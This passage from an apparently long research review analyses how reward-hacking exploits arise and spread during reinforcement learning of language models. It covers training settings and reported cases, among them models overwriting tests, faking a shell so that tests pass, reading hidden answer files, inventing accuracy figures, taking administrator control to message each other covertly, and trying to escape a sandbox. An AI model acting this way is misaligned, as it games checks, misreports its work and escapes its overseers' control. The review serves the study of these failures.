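| *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) | 4 to 32 | 32 learned most from the same number of training samples, but the best size depended on available compute |
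| *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) | 8, 12 and 16 | Final coding accuracy was 15.6, 15.3 and 15.4 percent |

In *DiffGate*, the loss was largest, at 3.3 points, for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Small models fail more often, so a group of four is more likely to contain no correct answer, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. A developer who enlarges groups to help a weak model with hard problems would also make exploits more likely to appear, because a larger group is more likely to include any rare behavior.

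Using 16 rollouts per group instead of 8 made a negligible difference in the coding study, but correct answers there were common enough to appear in many groups of either size. An exploit that occurs in 0.09 percent of rollouts appears in about 0.7 percent of groups of 8 and 1.4 percent of groups of 16. Group size could therefore affect the exploit strongly even if it barely changes ordinary accuracy.

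### Learning rate and the penalty for drift

Deng and colleagues used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ by default and 3 × 10⁻⁵ in one of the eight forecast recipes. Judging by the zero errors, the exploit apparently did not take over in any of the ten runs at the lower rate.

A delay could explain this. In the takeover laws for plain policy gradient and GRPO, the number of steps is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so at the lower rate takeover should take 2.3 times as many steps. If takeover took 90 steps with the default recipe, as it did in the December experiment on the same loophole, it would take about 210 at the lower rate. Runs of the larger model averaged 193 steps, and the schedule reduced the learning rate further during each run. The exploit may therefore have been growing throughout, and the runs may have ended before it took over.

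A low learning rate also slows learning of the real task. To find out whether it makes training safer, researchers would have to compare exploit rates at the same genuine accuracy, not at the same number of steps.

The recipes also used two coefficients, 0.001 and 0.01, for the penalty on moving away from the reference model, but Deng and colleagues do not report the penalty's effect separately. The penalty is the coefficient times the KL divergence, which measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. If the reference model uses an exploit with probability p₀, switching to it entirely requires a divergence of at least ln(1/p₀), which is about 7 for a starting rate of 0.09 percent. The penalty is then about 0.007 with the smaller coefficient and 0.07 with the larger one. A lone exploit in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, so penalties of this size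 should slow an exploit's spread slightly at most.

Other experiments are consistent with this estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's models learned exploits described in their prompts at most of the penalty strengths it tried. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends a small penalty of 0.0001 because it stabilised long runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and helped keep its answers varied. NVIDIA also periodically reset the reference model to a more recent checkpoint, because the penalty otherwise came to dominate the updates. If an exploit had already become common, each reset would make it part of the new reference, and the penalty would then discourage the model from abandoning it.

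### The order of tasks

Developers often train on easy tasks before hard ones, so that the model has some successes to learn from at each stage. In Deng and colleagues' runs, this order led to earlier onset of exploitation than many of the alternatives. They suggest this happens because the hardest prompts are concentrated later in training, when the policy has already discovered an exploit and produces few correct answers to compete with it.

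The arithmetic of GRPO supports this explanation. In a group of 16 with no genuine solutions, a lone exploit gets eight times the advantage it would get in a group with twelve genuine solutions. Models may also attempt more exploits on hard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five finished models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games with planted loopholes. In most combinations of model and game, the exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty. That test involved no training, but if a model behaves similarly during training, a block of hard prompts would raise both the number of exploits and the advantage each one gets.

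The timing of the hardest problems may also matter. With 992 problems and 16 per step, one pass through the data takes 62 steps. In an easy-to-hard order, the hardest problems first appear around step 50 or 60, after the model has had many chances to learn the exploit on easier ones.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to look for task orders that would delay exploits. They designed several curricula by hand, chose four whose simulated onset looked promising, and ran real training on them. They also trained with four ordinary orders: random, easy first, most exploitable prompts first and most exploitable prompts last. On average, the chosen curricula reached onset 96.6 percent later than the ordinary orders. Their accuracy before onset, counting only correct programs without exploits, was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated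 and real onset was 0.79.

The gain is relative to the average of the four ordinary orders, which includes the easy-first order that hastened onset. The improvement over a random order alone may be smaller. The researchers also did not train with the hand-designed curricula that the simulator rejected, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the simulator and how much from the designs. Still, changing the order requires no extra computation and keeps every task in the training set. It delays an exploit but doesn't remove the loophole, so a longer run could still reach onset.

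The fitted simulator can also rank prompts by how strongly a rewarded exploit on one prompt raises exploit rates on others. A grid-colouring problem ranked first. Its example program returns the expected answers for the three printed inputs and 0 for everything else. The example programs for the next two prompts contain no table of answers. One returns the input number, which is right for the printed examples and for every prime number. Deng and colleagues describe all three programs as shortcuts, but an honest attempt could have produced the last two. This suggests that accidental exploits on a few prompts may help start the spread of exploits to other prompts.

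### What the initial exploit rate predicts

In Prime Intellect's keyword runs, words that were more common in the starting model's stories took over sooner. Deng and colleagues report that a policy with a higher initial exploit rate can take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. These results are compatible because the two comparisons vary different factors.

Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, so the starting rate was the main difference between its runs. Deng and colleagues compared policies and training recipes, which also differ in how many tasks the model solves honestly, how much a reward on one prompt affects others, and how large the updates are.

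Moya and colleagues' theory shows what the starting rate leaves out. They study the ratio of exploits to correct answers as training follows the average update. Its logarithm grows at the rate

a(1 − a) × (L + qD),

where a is the share of all answers that the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are exploits. D measures how different the update that favours exploits is from the one that favours correct answers, and it can't be negative. L, which the paper calls leakage, measures whether the updates that make correct answers more common than rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. It can be positive or negative. If the sum in brackets is positive, exploits gain ground.

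For a single prompt with three independent behaviours (exploit, correct, rejected), L is −1 and D is 2, so exploits gain on correct answers only if they make up more than half of accepted answers. The model in the LeetCode experiment started with about 20 percent correct answers and 0.09 percent exploits, so q, the exploit share of accepted answers, was about 0.45 percent. Exploits should therefore have become rarer relative to correct answers, but they took over in every run.

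The explanation must lie in how real training differs from this simple case. Some problems have no correct answers at the start, so q is close to 1 for them, and the exploit spreads to other problems through the shared weights. Leakage can also be positive, because a program that both solves the problem and replaces the test function earns full reward, which makes replacement more common. Neither effect depends only on the initial exploit rate. The theory leaves out sampling noise, so it applies only after the exploit has been discovered. Moya and colleagues support it with experiments on one language model and on small bandit problems, where a policy makes a single choice per prompt.

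Even within one run, an exploit's starting rate can be a poor guide to how common it becomes. In Deng and colleagues' runs with printed examples, the programs that passed only those examples were at first relatively often ordinary wrong programs and much more rarely clear hardcoding, but hardcoding dominated in the end. A wrong algorithm that passes one problem's examples is usually no use on the next problem, whereas copying the examples works on all of them.

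The system prompt may also have affected when the keyword took off. For the hidden word "silver", Prime Intellect tried a system prompt that told the model it could optimise for any scoring pattern. With this prompt, the word took off at step 51 in the one-billion-parameter model, compared with step 64 without a system prompt. In the three-billion-parameter model, it had not taken off by step 100 with the prompt, but took off at step 66 without one. Each result comes from a single run, and Prime Intellect gives no initial rates for "silver" under these prompts, so the differences may partly come from the starting rate or from chance.

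A developer can therefore use initial rates to rank similar exploits under one recipe. This works especially well if each rate is multiplied by how often the checker accepts the exploit. Comparing two recipes or two models also requires information about training, from real runs or from a simulator fitted to them.

### How temperature changes a rare choice

Temperature affects discovery directly, because it changes how often the policy samples unlikely tokens. If only two tokens are plausible at some position, a temperature of T divides the log-odds between them by T:

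log-odds at T = (log-odds at 1) / T.

A token with a probability of 1 percent at temperature 1 has log-odds of −4.6. At a temperature of 0.6, its log-odds fall to −7.7 and its probability to about 0.05 percent. At 1.2, its log-odds rise to −3.8 and its probability to 2.1 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other starting probabilities.

| Probability at temperature 1 | At 0.6 | At 0.7 | At 1.2 | At 1.6 |
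|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 4.2% | 13.8% | 20.2% |
| 1% | 0.047% | 0.14% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.32% | 1.3% |

Temperature affects rare choices more than common ones. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.2 makes a choice that has a 10 percent probability at temperature 1 about five times as common, a 1 percent choice 45 times and a 0.1 percent choice about 300 times. The effect is weaker when many other tokens share the remaining probability, because a higher temperature makes them more likely too.

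A developer who looks for exploits in the starting model should therefore sample at the training temperature. If an exploit begins with a choice that has a 1 percent probability at temperature 1, auditing at 0.6 before training at 1.2 would underestimate the exploit's rate by a factor of about 45.

High temperatures also make long answers less likely to succeed. Suppose a correct program needs 200 tokens, each with a probability of 99.9 percent at temperature 1 and one plausible wrong alternative. The model completes it 82 percent of the time at temperature 1, but only 53 percent at 1.2 and 7 percent at 1.6. A lookup table of 30 such tokens succeeds 97, 91 and 67 percent of the time at the same three temperatures. Raising the temperature would therefore make a short exploit easier to discover and also make the genuine solutions that compete with it less likely to succeed.

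Deng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 in all their runs. They also used top-p sampling with p set to 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens at each position until their probabilities add up to 95 percent and discards the rest. If one token has a probability of 96 percent, the model can't choose any other. However many rollouts the run draws, the model can't begin an exploit there that needs a different token, and can begin one only where it is less certain. Later updates can change this by raising the other token's probability enough to pass the filter.

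### Temperature in real training runs

No one appears to have published an experiment that varies the temperature during training and counts exploits. Khalifa and colleagues came closest, but they varied it only when testing models that had finished training on Countdown-Code. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples of cheating before reinforcement learning, used an exploit in 96.3 percent of answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and in 85.0 percent at temperature 1. For Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, the shares were 60.7 and 60.0 percent.

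Khalifa and colleagues interpret the drop in the first model as a sign that training had concentrated its probability on one stereotyped exploit. At temperature 0 a model always makes its most likely choice, so the rise to 96 percent is expected when exploits are the most likely answer to nearly every puzzle. The second model's stable rate suggests that it nearly always cheated on some puzzles and rarely on others. These results apply to established exploits, and a rare exploit should become even less frequent as temperature falls.

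Most research on temperature during training measures correct answers. Some of it also tracks entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as more tokens become plausible. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared several temperatures for a model trained on mathematics and code. At 0.6, entropy started at about 0.15, and the model explored too little to reach its best results. At 1.0, entropy started at about 0.4 and fell to 0.22. The paper recommends a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3, about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 91 and 9 percent.

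*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that route each token through different parts of the network. Accuracy improved as temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0, but higher temperatures did not reliably help. The best temperature for correct answers may therefore be well above the 0.6 or 0.7 that some runs use. Raising it to improve accuracy also raises the rate of rare exploits.

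A high temperature at the start does not keep a model exploring. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* used a temperature of 1.2, but entropy still fell throughout training. The higher temperature only delayed the model's collapse onto a narrow set of answers. As the model's probabilities become more extreme, the same temperature produces less variety. An exploit the model has not found by then would also become harder to sample, unless updates on other answers happen to make it more likely.

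Newer methods adjust temperature more selectively. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) uses the task reward to train the model to choose its own temperature as it writes, and reports better results than with fixed temperatures. This training would reinforce a temperature choice that leads to a rewarded exploit just as it would one that leads to a correct solution.

In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead sample some of each prompt's rollouts at a low temperature and the rest at a high one. The difference in average reward between the two sets estimates how much the extra exploration helped on that prompt. They train the model only on the high-temperature rollouts and give more credit to tokens at temperature-sensitive positions. The method reached the same accuracy up to 36 percent faster than strong alternatives, without using more rollouts.

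Lin and colleagues did not test loopholes, but their design could reinforce exploits. If the low-temperature rollouts all fail on a hard prompt and one high-temperature rollout finds an exploit, the exploit gets the full advantage of a lone success. Its opening line, where the model departed from its usual approach, would probably also receive more credit than the predictable code that follows.

### Encouraging exploration in gridworlds

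Exploration can also fail to prevent exploits when the exploit is easy and the intended behaviour is rare. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this using text versions of gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one cell at a time. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO, with a group size of 4 and a coefficient of 0.01 on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They trained the agent on one reward and used a second, hidden reward to measure the behaviour they wanted.

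In the Boat Race map, the agent is meant to complete laps around a track. It earns reward for entering arrow tiles, so it can collect reward indefinitely by stepping on and off a single tile. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled on this loop and earned about 22 points of visible reward, but their hidden reward stayed close to zero, compared with about 50 for full laps. Before training, they scored poorly on both rewards.

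In another map, Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The safe behaviour is to take the longer path whether or not the supervisor is there. The models learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points of visible reward and 25 of hidden reward, but Çağatan and Zhao had to stop its runs on these two maps before training fully converged.

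To encourage exploration, the researchers added a prompt telling the agent to value unexplored areas and to consider that a path that looks worse might turn out better. The agent explored more in Absent Supervisor at first, but once it found the shortcut, it settled on the same behaviour as before, only later. Showing the agent its last ten moves instead of two made no difference. An algorithm that gives credit to individual moves didn't help either, because the agent rarely tried the safe path, so there was little to credit.

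The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which adds reward for keeping token probabilities spread out. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models learned the same exploits. With 0.1, training broke down and the models wrote incoherent text.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that random variation in single tokens is a poor way to produce a different plan, which requires many unusual choices in a row. Suppose an agent in the loop has a 10 percent chance of moving onward along the track at each of five cells. It gets past all five about once in 100,000 attempts. If a bonus doubles the probability at every cell, the rate rises to about one in 3,100, and a group of four attempts would still almost never contain a lap. On the coding tasks with run_tests(), the exploit needs only one unusual decision, to define a function with that name, and the rest of the code is routine. Extra randomness therefore helps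 a model find that exploit much more than it helps the agent find a lap.

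## Reports from large models and from developers' own training

Most of the training runs described so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and several of those models never found the planted exploit. The evidence on larger models is less controlled. It comes from one outside team that trained two of them, from tests of finished models, and from developers' accounts of their own runs.

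### GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on a wide collection of coding tasks with loopholes. Some tasks came from public sets such as SWE-bench, where a model fixes real bugs in software projects. The researchers wrote others to cover as many kinds of exploit as possible. They never told the models that exploits existed, in prompts or in training documents. But they used a curriculum to encourage exploration, and they changed the mix of tasks during training because the models mastered some sooner than others.

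With this help, both models found their first exploits fairly easily. GPT-OSS-120b most often overwrote the tests or returned the expected outputs. On one set of tasks, which had many tests that a program could neither overwrite nor special-case, it replaced bash, the program that runs shell commands, with a dummy that always reports success. The researchers had thought it would have to reason about each of these tasks separately. Kimi K2.5 mostly hardcoded expected outputs and never wrote that it was going to cheat, whereas GPT-OSS-120b often thought about an honest solution first and then wrote that it could cheat.

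In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, GPT-OSS-120b learned exploits only when the prompt described them. The variety of loopholes may explain the different result, since a run needs only one reachable exploit to get started. Suppose a run has 256 rollouts per step, spread evenly over 20 kinds of loophole. If the model exploits 19 kinds once in 100,000 attempts and the other once in 500, the first exploit appears after about 36 steps on average. If the run had only one of the rarely exploited kinds, the first exploit would take about 390 steps. These rates are invented, but they show that the easiest loophole largely determines when a mixed run first finds an exploit. Reinforcing that exploit can then make the model more likely to try others.

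The two models had also completed their developers' training before Yudelson and Ivanov's runs began. They may have encountered similar exploits there, so the runs could have revived behavior learned earlier. Wu and Tang chose older models for their LeetCode experiments to reduce this risk.

Kimi K2.5 started with a lower tendency to exploit its tasks, and the researchers had more trouble finding good training settings for it. It never found an exploit on the SWE-Fixer group of tasks. The researchers suggest that the less successful training may be the reason, but the low starting rate could also explain it, and one run isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

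On tasks they had not trained on, both models attempted exploits much more often than before, but they rarely searched for long. They often stopped after trying the first exploit they came up with, even when it failed. In a maze task, the file that calculated the reward was accessible in the file system, and the calculation was easy to fool. The models rarely looked for the file, but when they did, they used the flaw successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the slight penalty they applied to long answers during training discouraged exploration.

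They also repeat hearsay that Anthropic found it very hard to get Claude to discover exploits without documents or prompts describing them.

### One pair of DeepSeek models

If earlier reinforcement learning makes a model quicker to exploit new tasks, finished models should differ according to how their developers trained them. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, letting them run commands and read files. Scoring scripts and grading data were left where a model could find them, as is common in public benchmarks, but Thaman planted no flaws. The study then used automatic rules to search the log of each run for six kinds of exploit, including reading leaked answers and tampering with the scoring code.

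Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero, the first model trained in *DeepSeek-R1*, went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 percent of evaluations (95 percent interval, 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5).

In one task, R1-Zero had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and inferred that the script never loaded the classifier. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of the classifier. In its reasoning, it wrote that it was prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

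The overall gap is too large to be due to chance, but the breakdown by task is less reliable. Thaman's sampling plan implies about 275 evaluations per model, so V3's rate corresponds to about two exploits. Two exploits can fall in at most two of the four task families, yet V3's published rates are between 0.4 and 0.8 percent in all four. Those rates must have been calculated some other way, and they add little to the overall comparison.

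Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining. R1-Zero was trained from the same base model as V3, not from V3 itself, and the benchmark did not measure how often that base model exploits its tasks. If the base model's rate were 5 percent, fine-tuning on examples would have lowered the rate in V3 and reinforcement learning would have raised it in R1-Zero. If it were 14 percent, reinforcement learning would not have changed the rate, and fine-tuning would account for the whole gap.

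R1-Zero also reasons at length before it acts, so it may find more opportunities. Even if reinforcement learning caused the gap, the comparison can't show whether R1-Zero discovered exploits during training or became more persistent in general. A single pair of models also can't show how much the gap would vary if DeepSeek repeated both training runs.

Thaman finds the same pattern at other developers, where models that rely more on reinforcement learning and explicit reasoning used exploits more often than others from the same company. The table lists one pair of models per developer, with the more reasoning-focused model second.

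| Developer | Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |

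The models in each pair differ in capability, age and much else. In Anthropic's pair, the older model has the higher exploit rate. Thaman groups Claude Sonnet 4.5 with models whose reinforcement learning is one part of a broader process aimed at safety and helpfulness, so training that includes reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily leave a model with a high exploit rate.

The harder versions have the same loopholes but take more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls per successful honest solution instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often, and the ratio of R1-Zero's exploit rate to V3's fell from 23 to about six. V3 was therefore more prone to use exploits on hard tasks than its 0.6 percent rate on the original versions suggests. An exploit rate measured on easy tasks during training would similarly understate how often the policy samples exploits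 on hard ones.

### Discovery within one long episode

Language models can also discover an exploit during an episode and use it again before the episode ends. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested this with Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a five-letter word. The researchers hid a file containing the answer in a file system the model could search, and counted any reading of it as an exploit. Each model played ten games in a row, with all earlier games still in its context, and repeated this 20 times.

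GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first read the answer file. They then read it in almost every later game. In one run, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that a decrypted file had revealed the previous answer, and it proposed trying the same approach again. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 never used the exploit in this test.

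No weights changed during these games. The exploit carried over from one game to the next only because the earlier games were still in the model's context, so a new conversation would start at the original exploit rate. The model also had to infer from the text that the file helped. A weight update doesn't require that inference and lasts beyond the episode, but it usually raises a rare exploit's probability only a little, while a single success in context can make the next use almost certain.

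When training consists of long episodes, both processes can operate together. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance per game of finding the answer file, and always uses it again once it has found it. In episodes of ten games, the model finds the file in about 18 percent of episodes and uses it in about 10 percent of all games, compared with 2 percent if it had no memory of earlier games. When the model finds the file early in an episode, it wins more games and earns more reward, so the update strengthens both the search that led to the file and the reading of it.

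The researchers varied how hard the file was to find, from a version where the prompt gave its location to one where the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. Each model made 30 attempts at each difficulty level. Exploit rates fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the file when the prompt gave its location but never when they had to look for it, even if it was in their starting directory.

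The models' perfect exploit rate at the easiest level may partly reflect a belief that the prompt allowed them to read the file. They used no exploits at the other levels, but 30 attempts without an exploit only rule out rates above about 10 percent. Reinforcement learning could easily find an exploit that a model uses in 1 percent of attempts.

The researchers argue that repeatedly reading the same file shows deliberate exploitation, since a model is unlikely to find it by chance in game after game. They acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity. The first reading is therefore weaker evidence of intent than later ones, as with EleutherAI's accidental early exploits.

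### Exploits in Alibaba's coding runs

Developers increasingly train models in long episodes of reading files and running commands. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes exploits that appeared while Alibaba's Qwen team trained an 80-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project whose public copy on GitHub, a code-hosting site, already contains the fix. The team used the standard protections, which remove the project's links to GitHub and the labels that point to later versions.

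During later stages of reinforcement learning, the model began to get around these protections by reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading the project's history with other commands. The team couldn't disconnect the model from the internet because it needed to install packages and read documentation, so they blocked any command that combined a project's web address with a download command, and told the model which action was prohibited. After inspecting episodes by hand, they concluded that the new rule had effectively eliminated the exploits.

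The team attributes the new exploits to the model's growing capability, but two other explanations are possible. If the sharpening hypothesis is right, the starting model may already have run such commands occasionally, and training only made them common enough to notice. Episodes also grew longer, which gives the model more chances to use an exploit even if its chance per turn stays the same. In the run with the final safeguards, the average episode grew from 50 to 130 turns. A model with a one in 10,000 chance per turn of trying to download the fix would try in 0.5 percent of 50-turn episodes and 1.3 percent of 130-turn episodes.

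The team plots benchmark scores against training steps with and without the blocking rule. It says only that the exploits occurred in the later stages of training, and doesn't give their starting rate or the number of rollouts before the first one. Readers therefore can't tell whether discovery or amplification took longer.

*Maco-RL* (2026), which trained agents on a mixture of tasks, reports one of the few published rates of unplanned exploits during training. The models copied existing solutions from the project history, build folders, package archives and software caches. In one early run, they did so in 12.33 percent of all episodes on CodeWorld, one of the task sets, and in 42.84 percent of the episodes that earned a positive reward. At most 29 percent of episodes therefore earned a positive reward, a little over half of them without copying.

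These exploits were already widespread, so the figures don't measure how rare they were before training. They measure the share of reinforcement that went to exploits, which averaged 43 percent. In the simplest case of Moya and colleagues' theory, exploits need half of the reinforcement to gain on correct answers. The share may well have been higher on hard tasks, where honest solutions were probably rarer. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

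### OpenAI's accounts of its own training

In March 2025, OpenAI published an early first-hand account of models cheating during training, a paper by Baker and colleagues on monitoring reasoning models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces excerpts of the reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote when they turned to cheating. In one, the model writes that its program still runs out of time and then looks for the simplest hack. Another reads, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." The excerpts show models planning exploits within an episode, at least once after an honest attempt had failed. They don't include exploit rates or training steps, so they don't show when the models first found these exploits.

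A year later, OpenAI examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced its o3 model, before any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the model increasingly reasoned about how its tasks were scored or monitored, even when nothing in the task mentioned scoring. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which it wrote that it might be being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this training included no alignment tasks. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed existed.

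OpenAI reports that successful reward hacking nevertheless remained very rare across all training environments over the same period, but it gives no figure. It also doesn't state when the first exploit occurred or how many rollouts the period included. Rates of "observed" exploits depend on what the company's detectors can find.

Reasoning about graders could still help a model discover exploits later. Many exploits begin with a search for the grader, just as rewriting a test file begins with opening it. Training could strengthen this first step for legitimate reasons, because guessing what a grader expects can help a model produce a correct and complete answer. The model could then become more likely to find an exploit even though no exploit has yet earned reward. OpenAI did not test this directly, but it describes such reasoning as broadly useful for obtaining reward.

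Rogero also summarises a simpler case that OpenAI described in April 2026, in which several of its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had trained a model with a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The model learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used its answers to fine-tune later models. The model probably discovered the exploit easily, since a model asked to be playful will sometimes mention a goblin. The case resembles Prime Intellect's hidden words, except that nobody had planted the preference. The behaviour also carried over from one training run to the next, as it did with o4-mini's cheating solutions in Countdown-Code.

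Rogero, relying on a conference presentation by Wallace and Dalton, reports a more serious case in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months. They first used it to exchange messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It withdrew the access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

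In ordinary GRPO, a discovery in one rollout can help other rollouts only through a weight update. If agents share messages, one agent's discovery could reach many others in the same step, and the first update could reinforce hundreds of exploits instead of one. This is an inference from the account, which doesn't describe what the agents' messages contained.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

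Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic believes the model learned this on tasks whose prompts did mention one. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training by returning to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again.

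The habits took at most about three days to become noticeable, but it is unclear when the model discovered them, because the earlier checkpoint may already have produced such notes at a low rate. Returning to that checkpoint would have lowered the exploit rate without removing the loophole, so changing the environments was probably the more important part of the fix. Anthropic does not report an initial rate, training step or number of rollouts for either habit.

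By spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them, and reward hacks and configuration errors were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. During this freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. The percentage of faulty environments doesn't show how many exploits occurred, because some loopholes may not have been used in any rollout and one easy loophole could have produced thousands of exploits.

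Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. In an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had not detected a tendency to exploit rewards until late in training. Anthropic repeated in a later assessment of its security incidents that reducing reward hacking during reinforcement learning is becoming harder.

To study what happens without these controls, Anthropic deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of its own faulty environments. The model was strongly motivated to achieve high scores, and in simulations it tried to break out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward function. In some of the 80 environments, monitors had caught a model using an exploit during a real training run, and in the others, reviewers had found a loophole by inspection. Anthropic doesn't report how many environments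 were in each group. Checking the original logs to see whether models used the loopholes that reviewers found would show how often ordinary training misses an available exploit.
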